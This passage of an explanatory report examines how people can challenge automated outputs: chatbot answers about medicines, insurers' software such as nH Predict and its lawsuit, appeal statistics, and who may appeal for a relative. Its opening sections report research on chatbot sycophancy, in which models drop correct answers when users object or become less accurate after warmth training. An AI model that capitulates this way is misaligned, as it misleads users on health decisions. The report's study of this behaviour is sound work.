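The usual explanation is that developers train chatbots on human approval. People compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer, so if people reward agreement, the model learns to agree. Saadat and Nemzer summarise the main evidence, from a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. The study found that human raters and the automated systems that imitate them sometimes preferred a wrong but agreeable answer to a correct one, and that optimising for those preferences made models less truthful.

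Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. Three tests on each model gave nine comparisons, and training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 points. One test counted right answers that became wrong after a user's rebuttal, and preference training made one model slightly worse on it and two better. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the previous stage, in which developers train a model on example conversations.

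This is good evidence that preference training is not the main cause in these models. Human approval may still play a part, because the people who chose the example conversations may also have favoured agreeable ones. The largest commercial chatbots may differ too, and outsiders cannot examine them at each stage of training. Later training can make the problem worse. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

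Whatever the cause of capitulation, a crude remedy could also make chatbots less likely to correct their mistakes. Lee eliminated capitulation in Qwen3-4B by altering its internal activity, but the share of wrong answers the model corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. The model had no room to reason in that test, and Lee found that correction and capitulation were easier to separate when it could reason. Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect when replies were short, so adding that instruction to a question may not help.

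### What a useful challenge looks like

Researchers have tested parts of the following advice, mostly on exam questions and trivia. None of these experiments followed real users making decisions about medicines.

| What the user can do | What researchers have tested | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Add new facts instead of expressing displeasure | Tran found that supplying the correct answer repaired most errors, while disapproval alone repaired few | A missing fact about the patient will help as well |
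| Ask a neutral question in a new conversation | Neutral wording improved diagnoses in the radiology test, and Kim and Khashabi got their best balance from a new side-by-side request. A new conversation alone repaired none of Tran's 81 errors | Combining neutral wording with a new conversation will improve answers about medicines |
| Ask for a source and read it | Tran found that giving models a sentence containing the answer repaired 67 to 76 per cent of persistent errors | A user who asks for a source will get a relevant one and understand it |
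| Check outside the chatbot | These experiments did not test it | A pharmacist who has the full facts will catch mistakes that the chatbot repeats |

Sources can also mislead a chatbot. When Tran gave models a related sentence that did not contain the answer, the models corrected at most 12 per cent of their persistent errors and abandoned many right answers; one kept only 30 per cent of its right answers. Tran knew the correct answers and could therefore pick out the useful sentences. A user who does not know the answer cannot do this, but she can still check whether a passage addresses her exact question.

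### Questioning the medicines answer

If the daughter replies "Are you sure? That sounds wrong" to the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril, the chatbot may switch from "usually fine" to "no". The new answer would be right for her mother, but the daughter would have learned little from the change, because the same objection might make the chatbot withdraw a correct answer about paracetamol. If she wants a "yes" because her mother is in pain, she may also be able to get one by insisting.

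She would do better to add the facts she left out about her mother's kidneys and the other medicines her mother takes, including the doses. These facts give the chatbot a legitimate reason to change its answer. If it now advises against ibuprofen because of the kidney risk, she has a specific claim to check. If it apologises and changes its answer without mentioning any of these facts, she should suspect that it is only agreeing with her.

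She could then put the same facts into a new conversation, with the chatbot's memory switched off, and leave out both the first answer and the one she hopes for. An open question, such as which painkillers her mother should avoid and why, is better than a yes-or-no question. Huang and Zhang found that objections often pushed models towards the word "no", so a chatbot could answer "no" to both "Is it safe?" and "Is it dangerous?" after a user objects.

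If the two conversations disagree, her mother should not take the ibuprofen until someone qualified has answered the question. Even if they agree, the daughter can ask for a passage from an official medicines leaflet that covers ibuprofen, lisinopril and kidney disease, and check it in the leaflet herself.

The pharmacist can check the answer independently, which the chatbot cannot do. The daughter should give the facts before mentioning the chatbot's answer, so that it does not influence the pharmacist's judgement. The pharmacist may also ask about something she had not thought to mention, such as a recent blood test. If her mother is about to take the tablets, the daughter should skip the second conversation and ring the pharmacist straight away.

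## Human review and what appeal figures show

A pharmacist can check a chatbot's answer independently by working from the patient's facts. But when the mother appeals her insurer's end date, the reviewer may work for the insurer and may start from the software's figure of 17 days. She has little way of knowing whether the reviewer reconsidered her case or just confirmed the number. Appeal statistics, which critics of insurers often quote, are a weaker outside check on errors than they seem.

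### What a real second look requires

Yu distinguishes meaningful human involvement from a clinician's mere presence. To be meaningfully involved, clinicians need enough information to understand an AI-mediated decision, an opportunity to intervene, and the power to suspend or reverse its consequences. Yu also cites work that adds "cognitive space", roughly the attention a reviewer has to spare. These ideas suggest six conditions for an appeal like the mother's.

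The reviewer needs the authority to extend payment and enough time to decide whether to extend it. A doctor who must close 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which may not be long enough to read a therapist's notes. The reviewer also needs to know how people in their eighties recover from fractures and when the software tends to be wrong.

The fourth condition is that the reviewer can check primary evidence, for example by reading the therapist's notes or calling the ward. Otherwise, the second decision may repeat a mistake in the insurer's record, such as a wrong address for the mother.

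The reviewer should also be independent of the first decision. Assigning a different employee is not enough, because a new reviewer who sees "17 days" at the top of the file may look for reasons to agree with it. The insurer could hide the prediction until the reviewer has written down an estimate. Finally, the reviewer must be free from pressure to agree, such as a bonus that depends on how closely patients' stays match the software's predictions.

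Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for missing another. An excellent doctor who has no time, or who has plenty of time but no notes, will probably confirm the original date.

### How review becomes a formality

A reviewer may be right to agree with software most of the time, because the software may usually be right. But review becomes a formality when the reviewer would agree whatever the file contained. This can happen without anyone intending it. A reviewer who changes only ten of the first 200 decisions she checks may reasonably start to feel that careful reading is wasted effort, and then miss the next error.

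The evidence on how often reviewers defer to AI is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early signs of automation bias, but a more favourable score did not meaningfully sway the admissions officers in Lee, Alvero and colleagues' experiment. That experiment is little reassurance about how insurers' doctors review cases, because a doctor who has eight minutes and is given a predicted end date works in very different conditions.

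Some lawsuits allege that insurers' doctors barely review cases. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers, describes a complaint alleging that the PxDx system let Cigna doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that patients asked a court in October to let them sue on behalf of three million members. If the allegation is true, a doctor's name on a denial does not show that a doctor read the file.

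Several American states now require human involvement when insurers deny care. Mondaq explains that Maryland and Nebraska forbid insurers to deny care based solely on an algorithm's output. A doctor who glances at the output and signs might satisfy that wording. Arizona's stricter law requires medical directors to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement. But a regulator would need records of how long the directors spent and what they read to know whether they had complied.

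### The nH Predict lawsuit

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* is the best-known dispute over whether software or doctors decide coverage. The plaintiffs brought the case in November 2023, in a Minnesota federal court. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after patients leave hospital. The subsidiary took the name Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, and it uses a tool called nH Predict.

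According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million patients and estimates how many days of care she should need. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that the tool estimates how much function she will regain, how much therapy and help at home she will need, and her risk of returning to hospital.

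Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. A lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care to him and other patients.

The newsletter also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the tool's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Staff who let one patient stay longer than predicted would then need others to leave early. Such a target would clearly pressure staff to agree with the software, even if no manager ever discussed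 an individual patient.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. In its memorandum, the company says that care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator cannot determine that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors, reviews the patient's clinical information. Only these doctors deny care, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for patients' discharge and to help choose when to check whether a patient still qualifies.

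On this account, someone with authority and medical training already reviews every case that may end in a denial. But it does not show whether the doctors have enough time or are free from pressure. Using the tool to schedule checks also matters. Suppose nH Predict estimates 17 days for the mother and 30 for the woman in the next bed, and a coordinator schedules their checks to match. Even if both women are recovering equally slowly, the mother's case may reach a doctor nearly two weeks earlier. The prediction would then have affected when her care was questioned, even if the doctor never saw it and decided honestly. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

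The table separates what each side or investigator has said from what anyone has established.

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict replaced doctors in deciding coverage | The plaintiffs | UnitedHealth denies it, and the court has not decided |
| Managers set a target of 1 per cent | Reporting on internal documents | The court has made no finding about it |
| The tool has a "90% error rate" | The plaintiffs, based on successful appeals | UnitedHealth denies it, and the court has not decided |
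| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019 | A US Senate investigation | An investigators' finding, which does not separate the tool's effect from the contractor's |
| Lokken had the fractures, someone appealed for him, and his plan did not cover his later care | Both sides | UnitedHealth admits this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) |

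In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that UnitedHealth's plan documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining question is whether the company kept that promise.

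The ruling therefore let the case continue without finding that the software had decided anything. It also made accuracy less important, because the plaintiffs could win if software made the decisions and lose if doctors did, regardless of how accurate those decisions were. The case could end without anyone establishing how many patients lost care they needed.

The March 2026 order required UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence that would show what kind of review patients got. The company must produce documents about how it used nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. It must also disclose how it appraised, paid and disciplined the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about care. But the court did not require it to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs may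 learn how staff used the predictions without being able to test whether they were accurate. The court left for a later stage whether nH Predict determines coverage.

The parties are preparing to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action. The plaintiffs say members paid too much for plans that did not provide the promised review by doctors. In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a defence to this claim based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that companies have filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) cites an earlier case in which the doctrine did not protect a practice the company had not disclosed to the regulator.

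*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting class status and a trial-ready date of December 2027. These dates may have changed, because the court later extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

### The latest Medicare appeal figures

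Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve certain kinds of care before covering them. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year, 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those they reviewed on appeal. The American Hospital Association's *KFF* (2025) gives similar figures for 2023, with 3.2 million denials, of which 11.7 per cent led to an appeal, and a success rate of 81.7 per cent on appeal.

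Federal inspectors found that appeals succeeded even more often for people seeking admission to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. The insurers denied 12 per cent of requests. Patients and providers appealed against 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those they appealed. For denials issued by naviHealth, which handled half of all the requests, the insurers reversed 97 per cent of those appealed.

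The 97 per cent that critics of nH Predict often quote doesn't measure the tool's accuracy. It concerns requests to enter a facility, while Lokken's case and the mother's concern the end of a stay. UnitedHealth also says that naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, a year before the decisions the inspectors examined, and that its doctors never relied on it to deny such requests.

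If that is true, the figure creates a different problem for the company, which says a doctor reviewed each of those cases before denying it. Despite this review, either the doctors often refused care that patients needed, or they decided without documents that would have changed their minds.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

An overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed. It leaves out every denial that nobody appealed, so it doesn't measure the share of all denials that were wrong, though people often treat it that way.

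In an example with round numbers close to KFF's, an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 120 of them, and the insurer reverses 96 and upholds 24. We assume for now that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right. Nobody has checked the other 880. If all 880 were right, 96 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, or 9.6 per cent. If all 880 were wrong, the total is 976, or 97.6 per cent. We cannot tell from the appeals alone where in that range the true figure lies.

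More generally, let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and u the unknown error rate among denials that nobody appeals. The overall error rate among denials is:

e = ar + (1 − a)u

The overall error rate is lowest when u, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, is 0, and highest when u is 1. It equals the overturn rate, r, only if u equals r. If 20 per cent of the unappealed denials were wrong, the overall error rate would be 0.096 + 0.88 × 0.2, or about 27 per cent.

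| Denials | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prior authorisation, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% | 97.9% |
| All prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Nursing facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| The lawsuit's claim about nH Predict | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |

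The last row shows how little the "90% error rate" establishes. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the plaintiffs based it on the share of challenged denials that UnitedHealth reversed, and that they also allege only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The tool may often be wrong, as the plaintiffs claim, but 18 successful appeals would not prove it.

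These rates also cover only denials. In 2024, insurers denied 7.7 per cent of requests, so on the same assumptions they wrongly denied between 0.7 and 7.5 per cent of all requests. They may also have wrongly approved some requests, but patients have no reason to appeal against an approval.

Even the limits in the table are uncertain, because they depend on doubtful assumptions. KFF points out that an appeal may succeed because the doctor supplied documents missing from the first request. The insurer's denial could then have been reasonable given the documents it had, even though the patient needed the care. Some reversals are also only partial. An insurer that refused 14 therapy sessions might grant 10 on appeal, and KFF would count that as an overturned denial. An insurer can also uphold a wrong denial. Lokken's family appealed, his later care remained uncovered, and they still maintain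 that he needed it.

### Whether the unappealed denials were sound

People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, since a doctor's office won't spend an hour on an appeal it expects to lose. If so, the unappealed denials contain a smaller share of errors than the appealed ones, and the error rate across all denials is below 80 per cent.

Appeal figures suggest that many people who did not appeal an insurer's denial could have won. KFF found that the share of denials that were appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024. If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped noticeably, but it stayed above 80 per cent every year. This evidence is weak because insurers changed their rules over the same period.

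The American Hospital Association reports that insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. For rehabilitation facilities, individual insurers' rates ranged from 14 to 86 per cent. These lower overall rates make it harder to attribute the 95 per cent reversal rate for nursing facilities to leniency. The inspectors concluded that some patients had initially been refused medically necessary care, and they were also concerned about the denials nobody appealed.

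Appeal figures alone do not show u, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Independent clinicians could estimate it directly by taking a random sample of 400 unappealed denials, obtaining each patient's notes and deciding whether the care was necessary. Their estimate would normally be within about five percentage points of the true share, and the work would cost far less than reviewing every case.

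### Why few people appeal, and what delay costs

Low appeal rates do not show that patients are satisfied. In KFF polling, about two-thirds of people on Medicare considered delays and denials by health insurers a major problem. The appeal data do not record why people gave up, but the mother's case suggests some reasons. She is recovering from a fracture and may not know what evidence would help, and her daughter may not know whether she is allowed to appeal for her. If the mother stays while they argue, the family may have to pay the bill.

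The share of denials that people appeal also varies widely between insurers, from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS Health. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle disagreements before they become appeals. Appeals at Kaiser also had the lowest success rate, at 51 per cent. A low appeal rate can mean that people have few good reasons to appeal, or that they have good reasons but face too many obstacles.

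Even a successful appeal can come too late. Based on KFF's figures, insurers reversed about 380,000 denials in 2024, and each of those denials may have delayed a patient's care. The American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* argues that such delays harm patients' well-being. Someone waiting to enter a nursing facility might remain in a hospital bed or go home without the therapy they need.

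Delay can also benefit the insurer. If it reversed every appealed denial in the example of 1,000 denials, it would pay for 120 patients' care and still avoid paying for the other 880. An insurer can therefore have a generous appeals process and a policy of refusing too much care at the start. A high overturn rate should not be treated as proof that the system works, although the example shows only that insurers have this incentive, not that they deliberately act on it.

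### Whether organisations learn from successful appeals

A successful appeal helps one patient, but it helps others only if the organisation finds out why the first decision was wrong and changes something. If insurers were learning from appeals, we would expect them to stop issuing the denials they later reverse, and a smaller share of appeals would succeed. KFF's figures from 2019 to 2024 show no such decline. This does not prove that nobody learned anything. Doctors may keep sending incomplete requests, for example, and insurers may have corrected some mistakes while making others.

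Medicare's regulator has lacked the data to investigate. KFF says insurers report totals for whole contracts, which usually combine several plans, and don't separate nursing care from scans or wheelchairs. An insurer could reverse nearly every nursing facility denial and still have an ordinary overall reversal rate. The regulator is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. The inspectors recommended regularly collecting data on each request, including which contractor handled it, and fixing whatever is going wrong in the first reviews. The regulator neither accepted nor rejected their three recommendations on nursing facility denials.

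AI makes this more urgent, because developers may train new systems on past decisions. Michelle Mello, who co-wrote a Stanford study of insurers' use of AI, told KFF Health News that such systems could "replicate a bad human system". Suppose a developer labels the 96 reversed denials as mistakes and the other 904 as sound. If 300 of the unappealed denials were wrong, the developer would train the new system to repeat them. Insurers should therefore not treat the lack of an appeal as evidence that a decision was right. The random sample described above would also give developers more reliable training examples.

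### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services than private plans do. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot, known as WISeR, that tests wider use of prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that the government considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and electrical nerve stimulators. According to Mondaq, the government says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay.

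The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued in March 2026 to obtain records about the pilot's design, safeguards and performance. One of its objections is that the companies can collect up to 20 per cent of the savings from denied claims. A company could therefore earn up to $2,000 by refusing a $10,000 treatment. Clinicians who work for the company might resist that incentive, but it makes it harder to be confident that they are free from pressure to refuse.

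The pilot's early figures are hard to interpret. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that one contractor in Washington approved just 47 per cent of the requests it decided up to 30 March, and that patients in the pilot faced delays. Medicare Advantage insurers fully approved about 92 per cent of requests in 2024, and traditional Medicare approved about 77 per cent under its older prior authorisation rules. But the pilot targets services that the government suspects people overuse, so one would expect a lower approval rate even if every decision were correct. New rules may also lead to more incomplete requests in the first three months. Like an overturn rate, an approval rate cannot show how many decisions were wrong unless someone checks them.

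### Automatic review or review on request

An organisation can review every adverse output before it takes effect, or only those that someone challenges. One argument for reviewing them all is that 880 people never appeal. Even if only three in ten of their denials were wrong, 264 people would have been wrongly denied, nearly three times the 96 whose appeals succeeded. Many of those who don't appeal may be too ill to object, or may have no relative to do it for them.

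One objection to reviewing every denial is that it would take too much time. If a proper review took half an hour, reviewing all 4.1 million denials from 2024 would have taken about two million hours, a year's work for more than 1,000 full-time doctors. Reviewing only the appeals would have taken about 240,000 hours. Insurers under pressure to keep up might shorten every review until it became a formality.

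UnitedHealth says a doctor already considers every case before a denial, yet insurers reversed almost all of naviHealth's nursing facility denials when someone appealed. An appeal can add a missing fact, but an automatic review usually uses the same file as the first decision, so a second automatic check would do little for the mother unless the reviewer first asked her therapist for notes. It would do even less if software carried it out. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries for technology that could write requests, deny them, appeal the denials and review the appeals, although the filings do not show that anyone uses it.

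The best arrangement probably depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Automatic review seems worth the expense when a decision would end or withhold care that the patient cannot make up later. In the mother's case, a doctor who had not seen the prediction would speak to her therapist before day 17, and the insurer would keep paying until that doctor decided. For a refusal that is easy to reverse, such as one over a small reimbursement, review on request should be enough, provided the insurer also checks a random sample of unchallenged cases.

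Automatic review should not replace the right to appeal, since the mother may know something that neither doctor thought to ask about. The insurer should also test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a file with a known mistake. If they approve the denial anyway, the insurer needs to change how they work before relying on their decisions.

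## Who may challenge an output for someone else

The mother has the right to appeal her insurer's date, but her daughter will probably do most of the work. The insurer might refuse to discuss the case with the daughter, or it might accept an appeal from her that her mother never wanted. To avoid both mistakes, the insurer needs to know what role the daughter has.

### Five roles

| Role | Whose view counts | What she may see | What she may file |
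|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | The mother's | Only what her mother hands over | Nothing of her own; she delivers her mother's appeal |
| Helper | The mother's | What her mother shows her, or what staff share with her mother's agreement | Nothing in her own name; she can draft letters and collect evidence for her mother to send |
| Advocate with consent | The mother's, which the daughter argues for | Whatever her mother's consent covers | Questions and complaints, but a formal appeal only if the organisation's rules allow it |
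| Appointed representative | The mother's, within the terms of the appointment | Records relevant to the appeal | The appeal and its later stages |
| Guardian or surrogate | Her own, but she must follow her mother's wishes or best interests, as local law requires | Records relevant to the decisions she may make | Whatever her mother could have filed on those matters |

An appointed representative acts for someone who can still overrule the representative's decisions. A court-appointed guardian or a surrogate (usually a close relative) makes decisions for someone who cannot make them.

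The daughter's role may depend on the output. She needs no authority to question the chatbot's answer about two medicines. She can also tell the clinician about her mother's dizzy spells without anyone's permission. Privacy rules allow the clinician to listen to her, but may stop the clinician from discussing the fall-risk score with her.

### How the law gives someone authority

If the mother has a Medicare Advantage plan, she can appoint almost anyone as her representative, including a friend. Federal rules require them both to sign a written statement, such as the government's form CMS-1696, that sets out what the appointment covers and authorises the release of relevant health information. If she appoints her daughter, the daughter can submit evidence, receive notices and take the case to the next stage, but she gains no power over her mother's treatment. The appointment lasts a year,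 and it continues for any appeal the daughter starts in that time unless her mother withdraws it.

The family should sign the form early, because an insurer may give only two days' notice before it stops paying for care in a nursing facility. A patient who wants a fast independent review must normally ask by noon on the day before payment ends. If the form is not ready, the mother can call the reviewer herself while her daughter sits beside her with the notes.

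The privacy law HIPAA uses the similar term "personal representative" for someone whom other laws, usually state laws, authorise to make health care decisions for the patient. Hospitals and insurers must generally treat the representative as the patient when she asks for information relevant to those decisions. They can refuse if they reasonably believe she may be abusing or endangering the patient. If the patient agrees or does not object, staff may also share relevant information with a relative who has no such authority, but HIPAA does not require them to.

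A power of attorney is a document that names someone to act for the person who signs it. The signer must have capacity at the time, meaning that she can understand and make the decision in question. A "durable" power remains valid if she later loses capacity. The wording matters because a power over money may let the daughter dispute a bill without letting her see the therapist's notes, and some health care powers take effect only when the patient can no longer decide. If the mother loses capacity without having signed anything, many American states let a close relative make health decisions as her surrogate. A court can also appoint a guardian, but that takes time and removes some of the mother's rights, so it would be excessive for challenging one end date.

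In the European Union, Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise certain non-profit bodies to complain to a data protection authority or go to court for them. A body must have aims in the public interest and be active in protecting data rights, so the daughter cannot qualify and many patients' groups may not either. Each country decides whether these bodies can also act without being asked, which helps when people do not know that software affected them. Article 80 does not cover asking the insurer for human intervention. The mother would have to do that herself or through someone with authority under national law.

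### Supporting a decision or making it

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, whereas guardianship is based on the assumption that some people need others to decide for them. Countries that ratify the convention must give disabled people access to the support they need to use their legal capacity. Safeguards must respect each person's "rights, will and preferences" and protect against conflicts of interest and undue influence. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, although some US states recognise supported decision-making agreements.

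If the daughter were her mother's supporter, she would read the insurer's letter aloud, explain that software predicted the 17 days, and go through what would happen if her mother appealed, paid for more care or went home. Her mother would then choose, and if she chose to appeal, the daughter would help her even if the daughter thought the appeal was hopeless.

The UN committee that monitors the convention wants support of this kind to replace guardianship. If people have made serious efforts and still can't establish what a person wants, the committee says they should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences, based on what they know of her, rather than on her best interests.

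The case for following the person's will is that she has to live with the result and usually knows best what matters to her. The mother may prefer some risk of falling at home to another fortnight on a ward. Relatives and professionals have often used "best interests" to overrule disabled people whose choices they disliked. Under a best-interests test, a daughter could also replace the insurer's judgement with her own, leaving her mother with no more control than before.

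Defenders of the best-interests approach point to people whose wishes are unclear or depend on a false belief. Suppose the mother has dementia and wants to go home because she thinks her late husband is waiting there. Following her stated wish could put her in danger without giving her what she wants. For someone who has never been able to express a view about such matters, the "best interpretation" may be little more than the supporter's guess. The two approaches can overlap. In England and Wales, for example, anyone deciding in a person's best interests must consider that person's past and present wishes.

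The case for following her wishes is stronger when others can understand what she wants, even if it is unwise. When nobody can tell what she wants, there is good reason to appeal, because a successful appeal keeps care available and she or her guardian can still decline it. Without an appeal, she may lose that option on day 17.

### When the person and the relative want different things

Suppose the mother accepts the insurer's date because she wants to go home, but her daughter thinks it is too soon. The daughter should first check whether her mother understands the decision, since she may mistakenly believe that a doctor set the date or that nobody ever wins an appeal. If her mother still wants to leave once she knows the facts, the daughter should not appeal in her name. The daughter can still tell the ward about the stairs and say how much care she can provide at home, since that is her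 own decision.

Relatives may also disagree. If a son wants his mother to stay where she is and a daughter wants her to come home, the insurer should ask the mother rather than deal with whichever child agrees with its prediction. If she cannot answer, the insurer needs to find out who has legal authority. Either child can still correct an error in the record, such as a wrong address.

A relative who gains from a challenge may still be right. Bradley Ledgerwood, a plaintiff in the Arkansas litigation described below, has cerebral palsy, and the state's home-care programme paid his parents to look after him, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. When the state cut his hours, the family lost income as well as care. His parents also probably knew better than anyone else what help he needed. A reviewer should therefore know about their interest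 and check their account against other evidence, but should not disregard what they say. A relative who gains from preventing a challenge is harder to notice, because a challenge that nobody makes leaves no record. For example, a son who expects to inherit his mother's savings might discourage her from paying for care while she appeals.

Capacity can come and go, for instance when an older patient becomes confused after surgery. It also depends on the decision, so the mother might be able to choose her daughter as her representative but not follow the details of an appeal. Her daughter should ask her when she is most alert and write down the answer. If a deadline will pass before her mother is clear-headed, someone with authority can file the appeal and withdraw it later if she objects.

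Sometimes the most persuasive evidence is something the person wants to keep private. The therapist's notes might show that the mother needs help at night because she is incontinent, which she has not told her children. The therapist could send the relevant page directly to the reviewer. The mother is also entitled to withhold the page from the reviewer, even if she might lose the appeal as a result.

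For *What patients and caregivers want to know*, Sonig, Deeney and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 20 caregivers, almost all of them parents, about software that infers a patient's mood or behaviour from phone and wearable data. Ninety per cent of the adolescents and 60 per cent of the caregivers raised a group of related questions, which included how clinicians would draw such inferences and whether they could challenge those that contradicted the patient's own experience. Because the percentages cover the whole group of questions, they do not show how many people wanted a right to challenge. With only 20 people in each group, they are also a poor guide to patients in general.

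The interviews suggest that parents and children may want different things from a challenge. Among caregivers, 75 per cent raised consent and control over the data, compared with 35 per cent of adolescents. One parent would probably not have told her child everything the software tracked, to avoid worrying the child. Some adolescents did not want the software to become another way for parents to monitor them. A parent who sees all the data to dispute a diagnosis would also see things the child had kept private. Eleven participants favoured showing patients the results first and asking permission before sending them to a clinician. A clinic could do the same before sharing results with parents, as far as the law on minors allows.

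### Idaho's budget tool

Some of the best evidence about challenging an output for someone else comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Medicaid pays for help at home so that disabled people do not have to live in institutions. Around 2011, Idaho began using a new tool to set each person's budget for this help, and some budgets fell by as much as 42 per cent, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020). The state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret.

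When adults with developmental disabilities sued in 2012, the first plaintiff, K.W., brought the case through a "next friend", a person who conducts a lawsuit for someone who cannot manage it alone. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the tool worked. An assessor visited each person, usually with a guardian or relative present, and entered their needs into software that converted them into a dollar amount. For one plaintiff, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments for her other needs.

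The lawsuit revealed that the state had built the tool from very poor data. It started with 3,512 people's records, threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong, and ended up using only 733. One record left after that first cut gave a person's budget as $24 million. State officials estimated that the tool gave between 10 and 15 per cent of people too little, but they had never checked. Staff used to reconsider budgets on request, and raised 62 per cent of those they reconsidered, before the state abolished this form of review. As with insurers' overturn rates, that figure covers only the budgets people questioned.

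The remaining appeals process was badly flawed. Assessors scored people in a 20-page booklet and copied the results onto worksheets by hand. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could read the questions and answers but not copy them, and the state did not allow the booklet at hearings, so nobody could prove a scoring error there. The booklet's publisher argued that copying would hurt its sales and help people prepare their answers. Hearing officers could not raise a budget, and although other officials could if a person's "health and safety" required it, no rule defined that phrase.

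The state expected guardians and support teams to help people appeal. But nearly 39 per cent of participants had no guardian or conservator, and 859 of them also had no close relative living with them. The state did not pay anyone specifically to pursue appeals. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice, and that a hearing alone usually took two to four hours.

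In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that both the tool and the appeals process violated the constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to plan how it would improve and regularly test the tool, define "health and safety", and let people use the relevant parts of the booklet at hearings. He also held that the state could not confirm a cut until a competent person had committed to helping the participant appeal. That person could be a relative, but the state could not just hope that someone would volunteer. This addresses the complaint that challenges mainly benefit people with capable families, because it makes the state responsible for finding help for everyone else.

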